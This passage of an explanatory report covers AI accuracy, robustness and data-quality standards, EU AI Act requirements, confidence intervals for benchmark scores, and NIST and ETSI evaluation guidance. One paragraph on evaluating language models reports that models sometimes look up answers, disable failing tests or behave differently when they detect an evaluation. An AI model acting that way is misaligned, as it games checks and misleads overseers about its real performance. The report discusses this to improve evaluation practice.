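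ISO/IEC 25059 is a broader standard, a quality model that lists characteristics developers and buyers can use to write requirements and check them for omissions. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), the draft that ISO put to a vote, defines "functional correctness" as the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed precision. It adds that people should expect some errors from machine learning and measure them carefully, and it refers them to TS 4213 for the measures. Other characteristics include transparency and how easily an operator can intervene to prevent harm. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard with the same main headings, and a draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems*, has been through a vote.

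The same text defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so a tester has to specify which ones the test covers. For the CV tool, they might be scanned documents, spelling mistakes and hidden keywords. If recall falls from 50% on clean files to 35% on scans, the report should give both figures. According to the draft, robustness and correctness can conflict. A tool that ignores small differences in wording will handle typing errors better but may confuse two similar qualifications.

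The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes how to choose and apply formal methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Testers should report inconclusive results too, because they don't mean the network is safe. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, although ISO/IEC has closed the vote on it. Most companies test robustness by trying many altered inputs and counting failures, so they would probably use part 3 the most.

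### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state their systems' accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. The cybersecurity duties include measures against attackers who tamper with training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes.

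The Act doesn't define "appropriate" or specify a metric. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it leaves the detail to the unfinished European standards. As Article 15 stands, the supplier of the CV tool could declare "accuracy: 97%" and leave out the 50% recall. Article 13 requires a little more: when appropriate, the instructions must describe performance for the specific groups on whom the system will be used. Neither article expressly requires a margin of error, which is most needed for figures on small groups.

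### How far to trust an error rate

The tool made 30 mistakes on 1,000 applications, an error rate of 3%. Another 1,000 applications from the same kind of applicants might have produced 24 mistakes or 37. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If a team repeated its test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

There are several ways to calculate one. Wilson's method works well for small samples and low error rates. With *k* errors in *n* cases, *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

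( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 errors in 1,000 cases | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 3 errors in a subgroup of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| 60 errors in a subgroup of 1,000 | 6% | 4.7% to 7.6% |
| 20 of 40 suitable applicants selected | 50% recall | 35% to 65% |

Suppose the subgroup of 50 consists of applicants over 60. Their observed error rate is twice the overall rate, but their true rate could be lower than the overall rate or five times as high. The test therefore can't show that the tool treats older applicants worse, much less that it treats them equally. If a supplier reports "no significant difference was found" after testing 50 people, that result mostly reflects the small sample. To find out whether there is a difference, the team would need to test about 1,000 older applicants, as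 in the third row.

The last row comes from the same test as the first. The sample has 1,000 applicants, but recall is calculated from only the 40 suitable ones, so its interval is 30 points wide.

Measuring rare failures takes much larger samples. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". After 100 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials with no other failures. If the team then changes the system to fix the fault, the earlier results no longer apply to the version it plans to release.

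When two models are tested on the same cases, how certain we can be that one is better depends on how many errors they share. ISO's introduction to TS 4213 gives the example of a new model with 97.8% accuracy where the best existing one reaches 96.2%. On 500 test cases, that is 11 errors against 19. If the models had no errors in common, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. If they shared 10 errors, the new model would have one error of its own and the old model nine, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty. The McNemar test, one of several in TS 4213, uses only the cases where the two models differ. Readers cannot run the test from two percentages without the case-by-case results.

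Checking more subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that checks 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one if the checks are independent. TS 4213 covers corrections for this, including Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, so a supplier that checks many small groups and corrects strictly may find nothing wrong with any of them.

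These calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will process in use. The interval of 2.1% to 4.3% accounts for random sampling error, but not for recruiters mislabelling applicants or a supplier testing the tool on office jobs and then selling it to a warehouse.

### Guidance for evaluating language models

The measures in TS 4213 apply to a language model when it chooses from a fixed list of answers. When the model answers in free text, someone has to decide what counts as correct, and the result can depend on the wording of the question, the model's settings and the number of attempts.

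In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes voluntary practices in three stages. Evaluators first define their objectives and select benchmarks, then implement and run the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. The document is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, but also for people who read evaluation reports when deciding what to buy.

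To address the problems above, the draft recommends a statistical analysis that accounts for both the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions. It also recommends that evaluators share details of the evaluation, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. The draft calls publishing full transcripts an emerging practice.

CAISI discussed its ideas with foreign counterparts before the draft came out. NIST reports that a December 2025 meeting in San Diego reached a preliminary consensus close to its own work. The group, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 it published its guidance, *Best Practice*, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* still cites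 the January draft of AI 800-2. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, and it covers automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results.

An evaluator who follows the network's advice first writes down the purpose of the evaluation and exactly what it should measure, then chooses a metric to suit. In hiring, for example, the network suggests favouring recall if the employer fears missing strong candidates and precision if it wants to filter out weak ones. The evaluator then checks whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard to separate the models, whether the models' training data may have included its questions, and whether it has enough questions for a reliable result.

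Before the final run, evaluators usually adjust the prompt and settings so that the score reflects what the model can do. The network describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

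On a small benchmark, following that advice leaves too few questions for a precise score. If an evaluator keeps 50 of 200 questions for the final run and the model answers 40 of them correctly, the score is 80%, with an interval of about 67% to 89%. Many competing models would score within that range. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than their share. With a small benchmark, it would often make sense to use fewer questions for tuning and keep more for the final run.

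The document recommends several trials per question, since answers can vary even when the evaluator sets the model's randomness setting to zero. How the evaluator combines the trials changes what the score means. "Pass@k" counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that gets a question right half the time has a 97% chance of passing with five attempts. Pass@k may be a fair measure for a programmer who can run each attempt and keep the one that works, but it would mislead a company whose customers see only one answer.

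When no fixed answer exists, another language model can act as a judge and mark the output against a detailed rubric. The network wants evaluators to compare a representative sample of the judge's marks with human ones. They should also keep full logs and read transcripts of failures, because models sometimes find the answers online, disable a failing software test or behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Results should include standard errors or uncertainty intervals, but these don't show whether a model looked up the answers, so the logs are at least as important as the statistics.

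### Objections to the NIST draft

Two groups of commenters told NIST that AI 800-2 was too narrow. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study agents argued that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of performance. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same 30% of tasks, which users can learn to avoid, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right, with reworded instructions, a record of how serious each failure was, and repeated trials as a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

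The other objection came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on NFHA's attempt to apply the draft when testing for racial bias in language models that recommend houses. The letter concludes that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody chose to look for it. The signatories asked for tests of unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in areas such as housing, lending and employment, for results broken down by protected group, and for monitoring after release. They also had a practical reason to distrust full automation, because people who checked the raw data from NFHA's test found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

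The Princeton request fits the draft's purpose better, since an evaluator can repeat and reword almost any automated test. The civil rights groups want NIST to say which harms evaluators must look for, a bigger step for a voluntary technical guide. But their criticism of the draft's starting point is hard to answer. It applies equally to ISO's testing process, because a supplier could follow its steps without testing for name bias.

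When NIST published the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may have to wait for a final text to see what it thought of them. Its August draft on the TEVV-Athlon framework partly meets both requests because it concerns the effects of AI systems in the real world, though NIST did not present it as a reply.

### This benchmark, or all questions like it?

A benchmark score of 80% can measure two different things, and its margin of error depends on which one the evaluator has in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines them as "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark could have come.

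If a model always answers the same 80 questions on a 100-question benchmark correctly and the other 20 wrongly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Narrowing that interval requires more questions, since rerunning the model on the same ones adds no information.

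Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. It may score 80 on the first run, but its score will vary between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of its benchmark accuracy from 4 points to about 1.3. Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, without saying whether they mean benchmark or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

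The report proposes a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that other fields already use. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *d*

A model has a 73% chance of success if its ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 1, and a 27% chance if it falls short by 1. "Mixed" means the method estimates a fixed ability for each model but treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution. Averaging *p* over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy.

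Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, often with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard could correctly rank one of those models above the other on the benchmark's questions without giving a buyer good evidence that it was better at graduate-level science.

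The method also provides information about the questions. Chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions were hard for the models. A group of models had the same average score, about 83%, on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied in different ways. They were more consistent from one attempt to the next on word problems about tables than on logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems.

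Narrower intervals require more assumptions. The GLMM assumes a shape for the distribution of question difficulties, and the evaluator has to check whether it fits. Any estimate of generalized accuracy also requires a population that the questions represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling, even in part, to choose their questions. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. For those benchmarks, it is unclear what population the questions represent, so a narrow interval might give false confidence.

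Questions also come in clusters. If a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions about each, and a model's answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, its 1,000 answers contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. In the extreme case, where the ten answers about each passage are either all right or all wrong, the true standard error is more than three times the usual estimate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier report for Anthropic in which Miller corrected for such clusters and argued for publishing uncertainty alongside scores.

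### How often evaluators follow these practices

Few benchmarks report how certain their results are, according to the available counts. In a review of papers from 2018 to 2024 by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These percentages are approximate because the 29 reviewers didn't always agree. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, 16% is low enough that the conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by a good deal.

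Those papers predate the NIST drafts and introduce benchmarks, whereas buyers mostly see the scores that companies and leaderboards publish later. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 such results for 5,816 models. It grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings were usually the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum answer length. Some of this information may exist in places that the software used to collect the results didn't read. But where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers none.

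Almost all of the scores were also reported by only one party. Reuel and colleagues found results from more than one party for only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where they could compare different organisations on the same metric, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. In a wider count of all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was 7.2%. The threshold doesn't account for sampling variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and readers can't tell which without confidence intervals.

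Some evaluators do report uncertainty, which shows that it is feasible. CAISI gave 95% intervals and standard errors in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its results. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 1.6-point gap is well within what chance would produce, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might suspect Google of exaggerating.

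## What do the standards require of data?

A confidence interval doesn't reflect faults in the data, such as mislabelled applications and unsuitable test cases. Separate standards deal with these faults, and the main international ones are the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. In Europe, Article 10 of the AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems, and JTC 21 is writing a standard, prEN 18284, on how providers can meet them.

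### Where the rules stand

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether data meets these requirements depends on the system's intended purpose. For example, applications for nursing jobs may suit a hospital's hiring tool but not a warehouse's. For systems that aren't trained, such as programs that follow hand-written rules, the requirements apply only to test data.

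The article contains no formulas or limits. The ISO/IEC series has more detail. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, gives the scope of the first four parts. BSI published the British edition of the fifth part as *Artificial intelligence. Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025).

| Part of ISO/IEC 5259 | Year | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | Overview, terms and examples |
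| 2 | 2024 | A model of data quality, measures, and guidance on reporting them |
| 3 | 2024 | Requirements and guidance for managing data quality |
| 4 | 2024 | A framework for the work itself, including labelling |
| 5 | 2025 | A framework for governing data quality |

Part 3 has the requirements for managing data quality but, according to its scope in Genorma's catalogue, doesn't define a detailed process, methods or metrics. Two companies can therefore follow it but check their data in different ways.

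Work on the European draft began in September 2024, and the draft will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to its project page at DIN, Germany's standards body. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the working group still had no working draft to circulate and needed more contributors. Portail Qualité listed the standard as under development in July 2026, and it was still unfinished in October.

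A companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, is further along. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that it opened for public comment in October 2026. The dataset draft refers to prEN 18283 for methods of reducing bias, so people had to comment on those methods without seeing the finished dataset rules.

The best public guide to the dataset draft is a set of slides by James Davenport of the University of Bath, who leads the working group. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the version of 25 June 2025. The outline covers the stages of a dataset's life from planning to retirement, though later versions may differ.

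### From planning to retirement

**Planning.** Article 10 requires a provider to make deliberate design choices, assess which data it needs and whether they are available, and state what it assumes the data measure. For example, a supplier that trains a CV tool on past hiring decisions would have to state whether it assumes that those decisions measure ability. The draft standard's clause on governing datasets covers this planning and links it to the provider's quality management system. The provider must also document the planning. *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act*, by Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis, lists data governance among the things a system's technical documentation must record.

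**Collection.** The provider has to know where its data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. For example, an employer may have gathered CVs to fill one vacancy and then passed them to a software supplier. Article 10 also requires the provider to identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The draft's clause on raw data covers "poisoned" data, which an attacker has planted or altered.

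**Labelling.** The draft covers labels separately from raw data and repeats the provisions on poisoning and bias for them. This makes sense because either can be flawed when the other is sound. For example, a CV can be accurate while the "unsuitable" label on it reflects a recruiter's prejudice. Asking a new panel to relabel the existing CVs might fix that, but collecting more from the same recruiters won't. According to the scope in Genorma's catalogue, Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259, which European bodies have considered adopting, gives organisations common ways to manage labelling.

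Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. It specifically mentions feedback loops, such as when a supplier trains a CV-screening tool on people the tool helped to select.

Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, since a team can't compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity. Missing data have also weakened audits of hiring tools. Article 10(5), in the Act's 2024 text, lets providers process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends,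 whichever comes first.

As of June 2025, JTC 21 was not writing a standard for this paragraph. Davenport says this is because the paragraph grants a conditional permission and imposes no requirement, and because the committee lacked both earlier work to build on and the specific expertise. He asks how anyone would standardise the phrase "strictly necessary". The question is fair, but without a standard, providers have no technical guidance, and they face legal risk whether or not they collect the data.

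**Release.** Before developers use a dataset, someone has to finalize its contents and describe them. The draft's clause on release takes its terms from ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 standard that classifies the information people need about an AI system. For the CV tool, a useful description would give the version, the dates and countries of the applications, the jobs they were for, who labelled them and which groups have few applications in the dataset.

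**Use.** Here the outline emphasises the "semantic independence" of test data. It doesn't define the term, which appears to mean that test cases must differ in content from training cases, to prevent the information leakage that TS 4213 describes. Searching for identical files isn't enough, because an applicant may have sent slightly different versions of a CV to two employers. Translations and synthetic CVs that a language model wrote from one template cause the same problem.

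In a later talk, *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, Davenport (2025) compared the problem to "teaching to the test", which language exams try to prevent by using unseen translations. He also cited the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars were in effect programmed to recognise the test track. The hard part is deciding how similar is too similar, since any two nurses' CVs will share a lot of wording. A supplier can reduce the problem by putting all of one person's applications in the same set and by testing on applications that arrived after the training data.

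**Maintenance and retirement.** Job titles and qualifications change, so a dataset that once represented applicants well may no longer do so. Article 10 mentions updating data but doesn't specify when to stop using them. The draft's maintenance clause includes retirement. Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after its release, so a supplier that deletes old CVs to protect applicants' privacy still needs records that describe what the CVs contained.

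### Five formulas and a census

A provider that wants to measure data quality can buy Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 or use a free report from ETSI. ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180, 2026) defines 18 data quality measures, which are formulas that turn a property of a dataset into a number. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but it recommends that ETSI turn the definitions into a technical specification.

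The report applies some of its formulas to the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test prediction methods. The training portion has 32,561 records with 14 attributes, such as age, occupation and sex. A label shows whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the census data |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Values present / (records × required attributes) | 99.1% |
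| Label quality | Correct labels / labels checked | 100% |
| Coverage | Categories present / categories required | 5/5 = 100% |
| Anonymity (risk of identification) | 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest group of people with the same identifying attributes | 1/1 = 100% risk |
| Representation bias | Protected group's rate of favourable outcomes / reference group's rate | 10.9% / 30.6% = 0.36 |

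The dataset is 99.1% complete, with 4,262 of 455,854 expected values missing. But the gaps are concentrated in three attributes, and 1,843 people, or 5.7%, have no recorded occupation. For a model that relies on occupation, that gap matters more than the overall figure. The dataset marks missing values with a question mark, so a program that counted only empty cells would report 100% completeness.

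ETSI based the label quality score on only 153 people, or 0.5% of the records. These people had capital gains above $50,000, so their total income must also have been above $50,000, and ETSI found that all of them had the right label. They are the easiest cases to get right. Checking the others would require evidence such as tax records, which ETSI acknowledges public datasets rarely include.

Coverage is 100% because all five racial categories on ETSI's list appear in the data. A dataset with 32,557 white people and one person from each of the other four groups would also score 100%. The score also depends on who writes the list. Davenport makes a similar point about software that identifies languages, where the provider chooses which languages count.

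To measure anonymity, ETSI groups people by age, race, sex and native country. The smallest group has one member, so anyone who knows those four facts about that person could find their record and learn their income bracket. ETSI's example is a 90-year-old man from South Korea. ETSI's formula gives the risk for the most exposed person. That is a sensible basis for protecting privacy, but it doesn't show how many people are exposed, because the risk is 100% whether there is one unique record or 10,000.

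### What a ratio of 0.36 shows

The last row of the table compares men and women. Of 21,790 men, 6,662 have the high-income label, against 1,179 of 10,771 women. The women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, is 0.36. ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias.

In hiring, such a ratio is a reason to investigate the employer or its tool, because whoever made the decisions could have made different ones. In another example from the ETSI report, a tool selects 80 of 100 applicants from one area and 56 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.70. The census label, however, records what people earned. American men did earn more than women in 1994, so the ratio may accurately reflect an unequal labour market rather than an error in the data.

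Whether the inequality is a problem depends on how the dataset is used. An economist who studies the pay gap needs the inequality to remain in the data. A company that trains a model to predict high earners, and then uses the predictions to decide who sees advertisements for well-paid jobs, would pass the inequality on. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to judge whether the dataset is suitable.

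Despite its name, the measure also doesn't show how well the data represent each group. Women make up only 33% of the records, and the ratio would be the same if they made up 1% or 50%. Treating the ratio as a target could make women's representation worse. A supplier could reach the passing ratio of 0.8 by deleting 5,951 women with lower incomes, but women's share of the data would fall from 33% to 18%. The supplier could instead raise the ratio by relabelling 1,456 women as high earners, but those labels would be false.

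### The same approach applied to jet engines

ETSI's second dataset comes from a NASA simulation of 100 aircraft engines that run until they fail. It has 20,631 rows with readings from 21 sensors. The data raises no privacy concerns, and the questions are whether the readings are plausible, stable and on time. It scored 100% for completeness, accuracy and consistency, which isn't surprising for data generated by a computer.

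ETSI calculated the accuracy score by taking 192 temperature readings from one engine and counting those within three standard deviations of their own average. Almost any stable sensor would pass. If the sensor read 10 degrees too high throughout, the average would also rise by 10 degrees and the score would still be 100%.

Comparing the readings with a known physical range would catch that fault if the tester knew the units. The ETSI report gives the expected range as 640 to 645 degrees Celsius in one place and 640 to 645 degrees Rankine in another. (Rankine is a scale used in American engineering, on which 640 degrees is about 82 degrees Celsius.) The inconsistency is partly due to NASA's documentation, which ETSI scored at only 75% for traceability because some units were unclear. This example supports the report's conclusion that many scores can't be calculated without metadata, which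 is information about the data such as units, collection times and the meaning of each field.

Some scores need information that doesn't exist. Timeliness measures the delay between an event and the arrival of the data about it, but the engine data are a fixed file. ETSI therefore simulated a network and found that 994 of 1,000 messages arrived within 100 milliseconds, so the timeliness score of 99.4% describes the simulated network.

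A supplier that combines scores must also choose which to include and how to weight them. ETSI recommends giving more weight to reliability, timeliness and accuracy for industrial data, and to bias, anonymity and fairness for data about people, but it doesn't set the weights. ETSI calculated eight scores for the census data. A supplier that averaged completeness, uniqueness, consistency, label quality and coverage would report 99.8%. If it also included the impact ratio (36%), anonymity (0%, since the risk is 100%) and confidentiality (0%, since nothing is encrypted), the average would be 67%. A buyer should therefore ask for the separate scores and how the supplier calculated each one. For instance, the 0% for confidentiality is not a fault in a dataset meant to be public.

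### Guides from Spain and Japan

Two public bodies have published free guides for organisations that have to apply these requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, developed its guide with companies in a "sandbox", a programme for trying out the AI Act's requirements with official support. AESIA (2025) links most of Article 10's provisions to specific sections of the guide and adds steps that aren't in the article, such as sampling. The guide also includes a self-assessment questionnaire, lists of data quality checks, and examples based on an employee promotion system, an insulin pump and a biometric attendance system.

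The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) is for a wider audience, including executives, engineers and auditors. It covers similar stages, from planning to decommissioning, but starts from the principle that data should be fit for their purpose. It advises organisations to weigh quality against cost, since exceeding the quality target costs more, and to build quality in at the design stage, when this is cheaper. For high-risk uses, it advises particular care over the data's origin, representativeness, bias and personal information. Neither guide is legally binding, and following the Japanese one doesn't guarantee conformity with any standard.

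The guides differ most clearly on errors. In its summary of Article 10, AESIA writes that data "will be error-free" and complete, but the article, which the guide reproduces in full, requires this only "to the best extent possible". The Japanese guide advises readers to accept that errors will occur and not to pursue perfection, which is closer to the European law. A provider that took AESIA's summary literally would have to reject the census data and nearly every other real dataset. AESIA's guide is still more useful for assembling a compliance file, because an authority will ask about Article 10 paragraph by paragraph. The Japanese guide is more helpful for deciding how much checking is enough.

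### When someone else trained the model

Most employers that use a CV tool neither trained it nor saw the training data. Under the AI Act, they are deployers, and Article 10 is mainly addressed to providers. Article 26 still requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control it. AESIA concludes that a deployer that controls its input data must take the same measures as a provider. That seems to go further than Article 26, because an employer that uploads CVs has no training set to govern. The employer can, however, check that the jobs, languages and file formats match those the tool was built for.

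The provider's instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy, describe any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, give relevant information about the training and test data. The provider describes the data more fully in the technical documentation, which it prepares for the authorities and has no general duty to show to customers. An employer can still learn a good deal by running its own tests on the tool.

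| Question | What the employer can do | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work for our jobs? | Have a panel judge recent applications, then compare its judgements with the tool's | Which faults in the training data caused any mistakes |
| Could the tool have seen the test cases before? | Use applications that arrived after the supplier finished training | Whether the training data contained very similar ones |
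| Do names or postcodes affect scores? | Change only those details and compare the scores | Whether the training data included enough people from each group |
| Where did the data come from, and who labelled them? | Ask, and make the supplier's answers part of the contract | Whether the answers are true, unless the contract allows an inspection |

The second row matters because an employer can't confirm that its test cases are independent of training data it has never seen. Using only new applications largely solves this, but each update to the model requires a new set. Small employers will also struggle to find enough suitable applicants. A test with 40 leaves an interval around recall that is 30 percentage points wide, and many firms don't get that many in a year. They could pool their tests through a trade association, or require the supplier to pay for an independent test.

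The supplier may not know much about the training data either, because many companies now build products on other developers' general-purpose language models. Such a supplier can document the CVs it used for further training and testing, but not the text used to train the original model. If it wrote instructions for the model but did no training, it might argue that Article 10 covers only its test data. That argument is doubtful, because the exception is for systems that don't use techniques involving the training of models, and the original developer did train this model.

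The AI Act addresses part of this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the main types of source, including the web domains that supplied the most text. An employer could learn from such a summary that a model relied heavily on English-language websites, but not how often the text associated nursing with women or whether a particular set of CVs was included.

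*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored major AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the areas in which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may come from new indicators and from companies scored for the first time, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The index also doesn't measure data quality, so a company could score well by fully describing poor data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A buyer that makes documentation a condition of purchase is therefore asking for something that at least one commercial developer already provides.

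## Who adopts the standards, and do any set a pass mark?

A buyer that can't inspect a supplier's training data can at least ask whether the supplier holds a certificate, a written statement by an independent body that an organisation meets a standard's requirements. In AI, that standard is usually ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems. It sets no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate, so certified companies choose their own. China's standard for generative AI services such as chatbots does set such limits.

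### How many certificates there are

ISO's annual survey of certificates first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). Global ACI is the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, which officially recognise certification bodies as competent. The survey counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it covers, as of 31 December 2025. Of these, 2.95 million were for the three most common standards, which cover quality, environmental management and workplace safety.

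These totals leave about 330,000 certificates for all the other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarises the previous edition of the survey, in which 13 of those standards already had about 271,000. If the survey still covers them and their combined number didn't fall, ISO/IEC 42001 had at most about 70,000 certificates, or 2% of the total. The real number is probably far lower, because the older standards have been growing too. Certificates for ISO 9001, the quality standard, rose by 9% in a year. AI companies often also hold certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, which had 96,709 in 2024.

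The survey covers only certificates from accredited bodies, so it leaves out the least reliable ones. It also excludes companies first certified in 2026. Company announcements mention certificates in Australia, India, Spain, the United States and the Isle of Man, but many holders never issue a press release, so the announcements don't reliably show where most certificates are.

A company's own claim to follow a standard is weaker evidence than a certificate, because an outside auditor examines the company's procedures before issuing one. A company that tells a survey it "follows" ISO/IEC 42001 may have had a full audit or may have given the document to one manager to read. For NIST's guidance, a buyer can usually get only the company's own claim, because NIST doesn't certify companies against it. Surveys that rely on these claims are therefore better at measuring which documents companies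 have heard of than how many companies have changed their work because of them.

### What the large developers' certificates cover

A certificate covers a stated scope, which may be much narrower than the whole company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covers four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for companies; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Auditors returned a year later for a surveillance audit, which checks whether the management system is still working, and reported no findings.

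The certificate covers Bedrock, but many of the models on Bedrock come from other companies. A customer can take the certificate as evidence of how AWS runs the service, but not of how those companies trained their models or chose their data.

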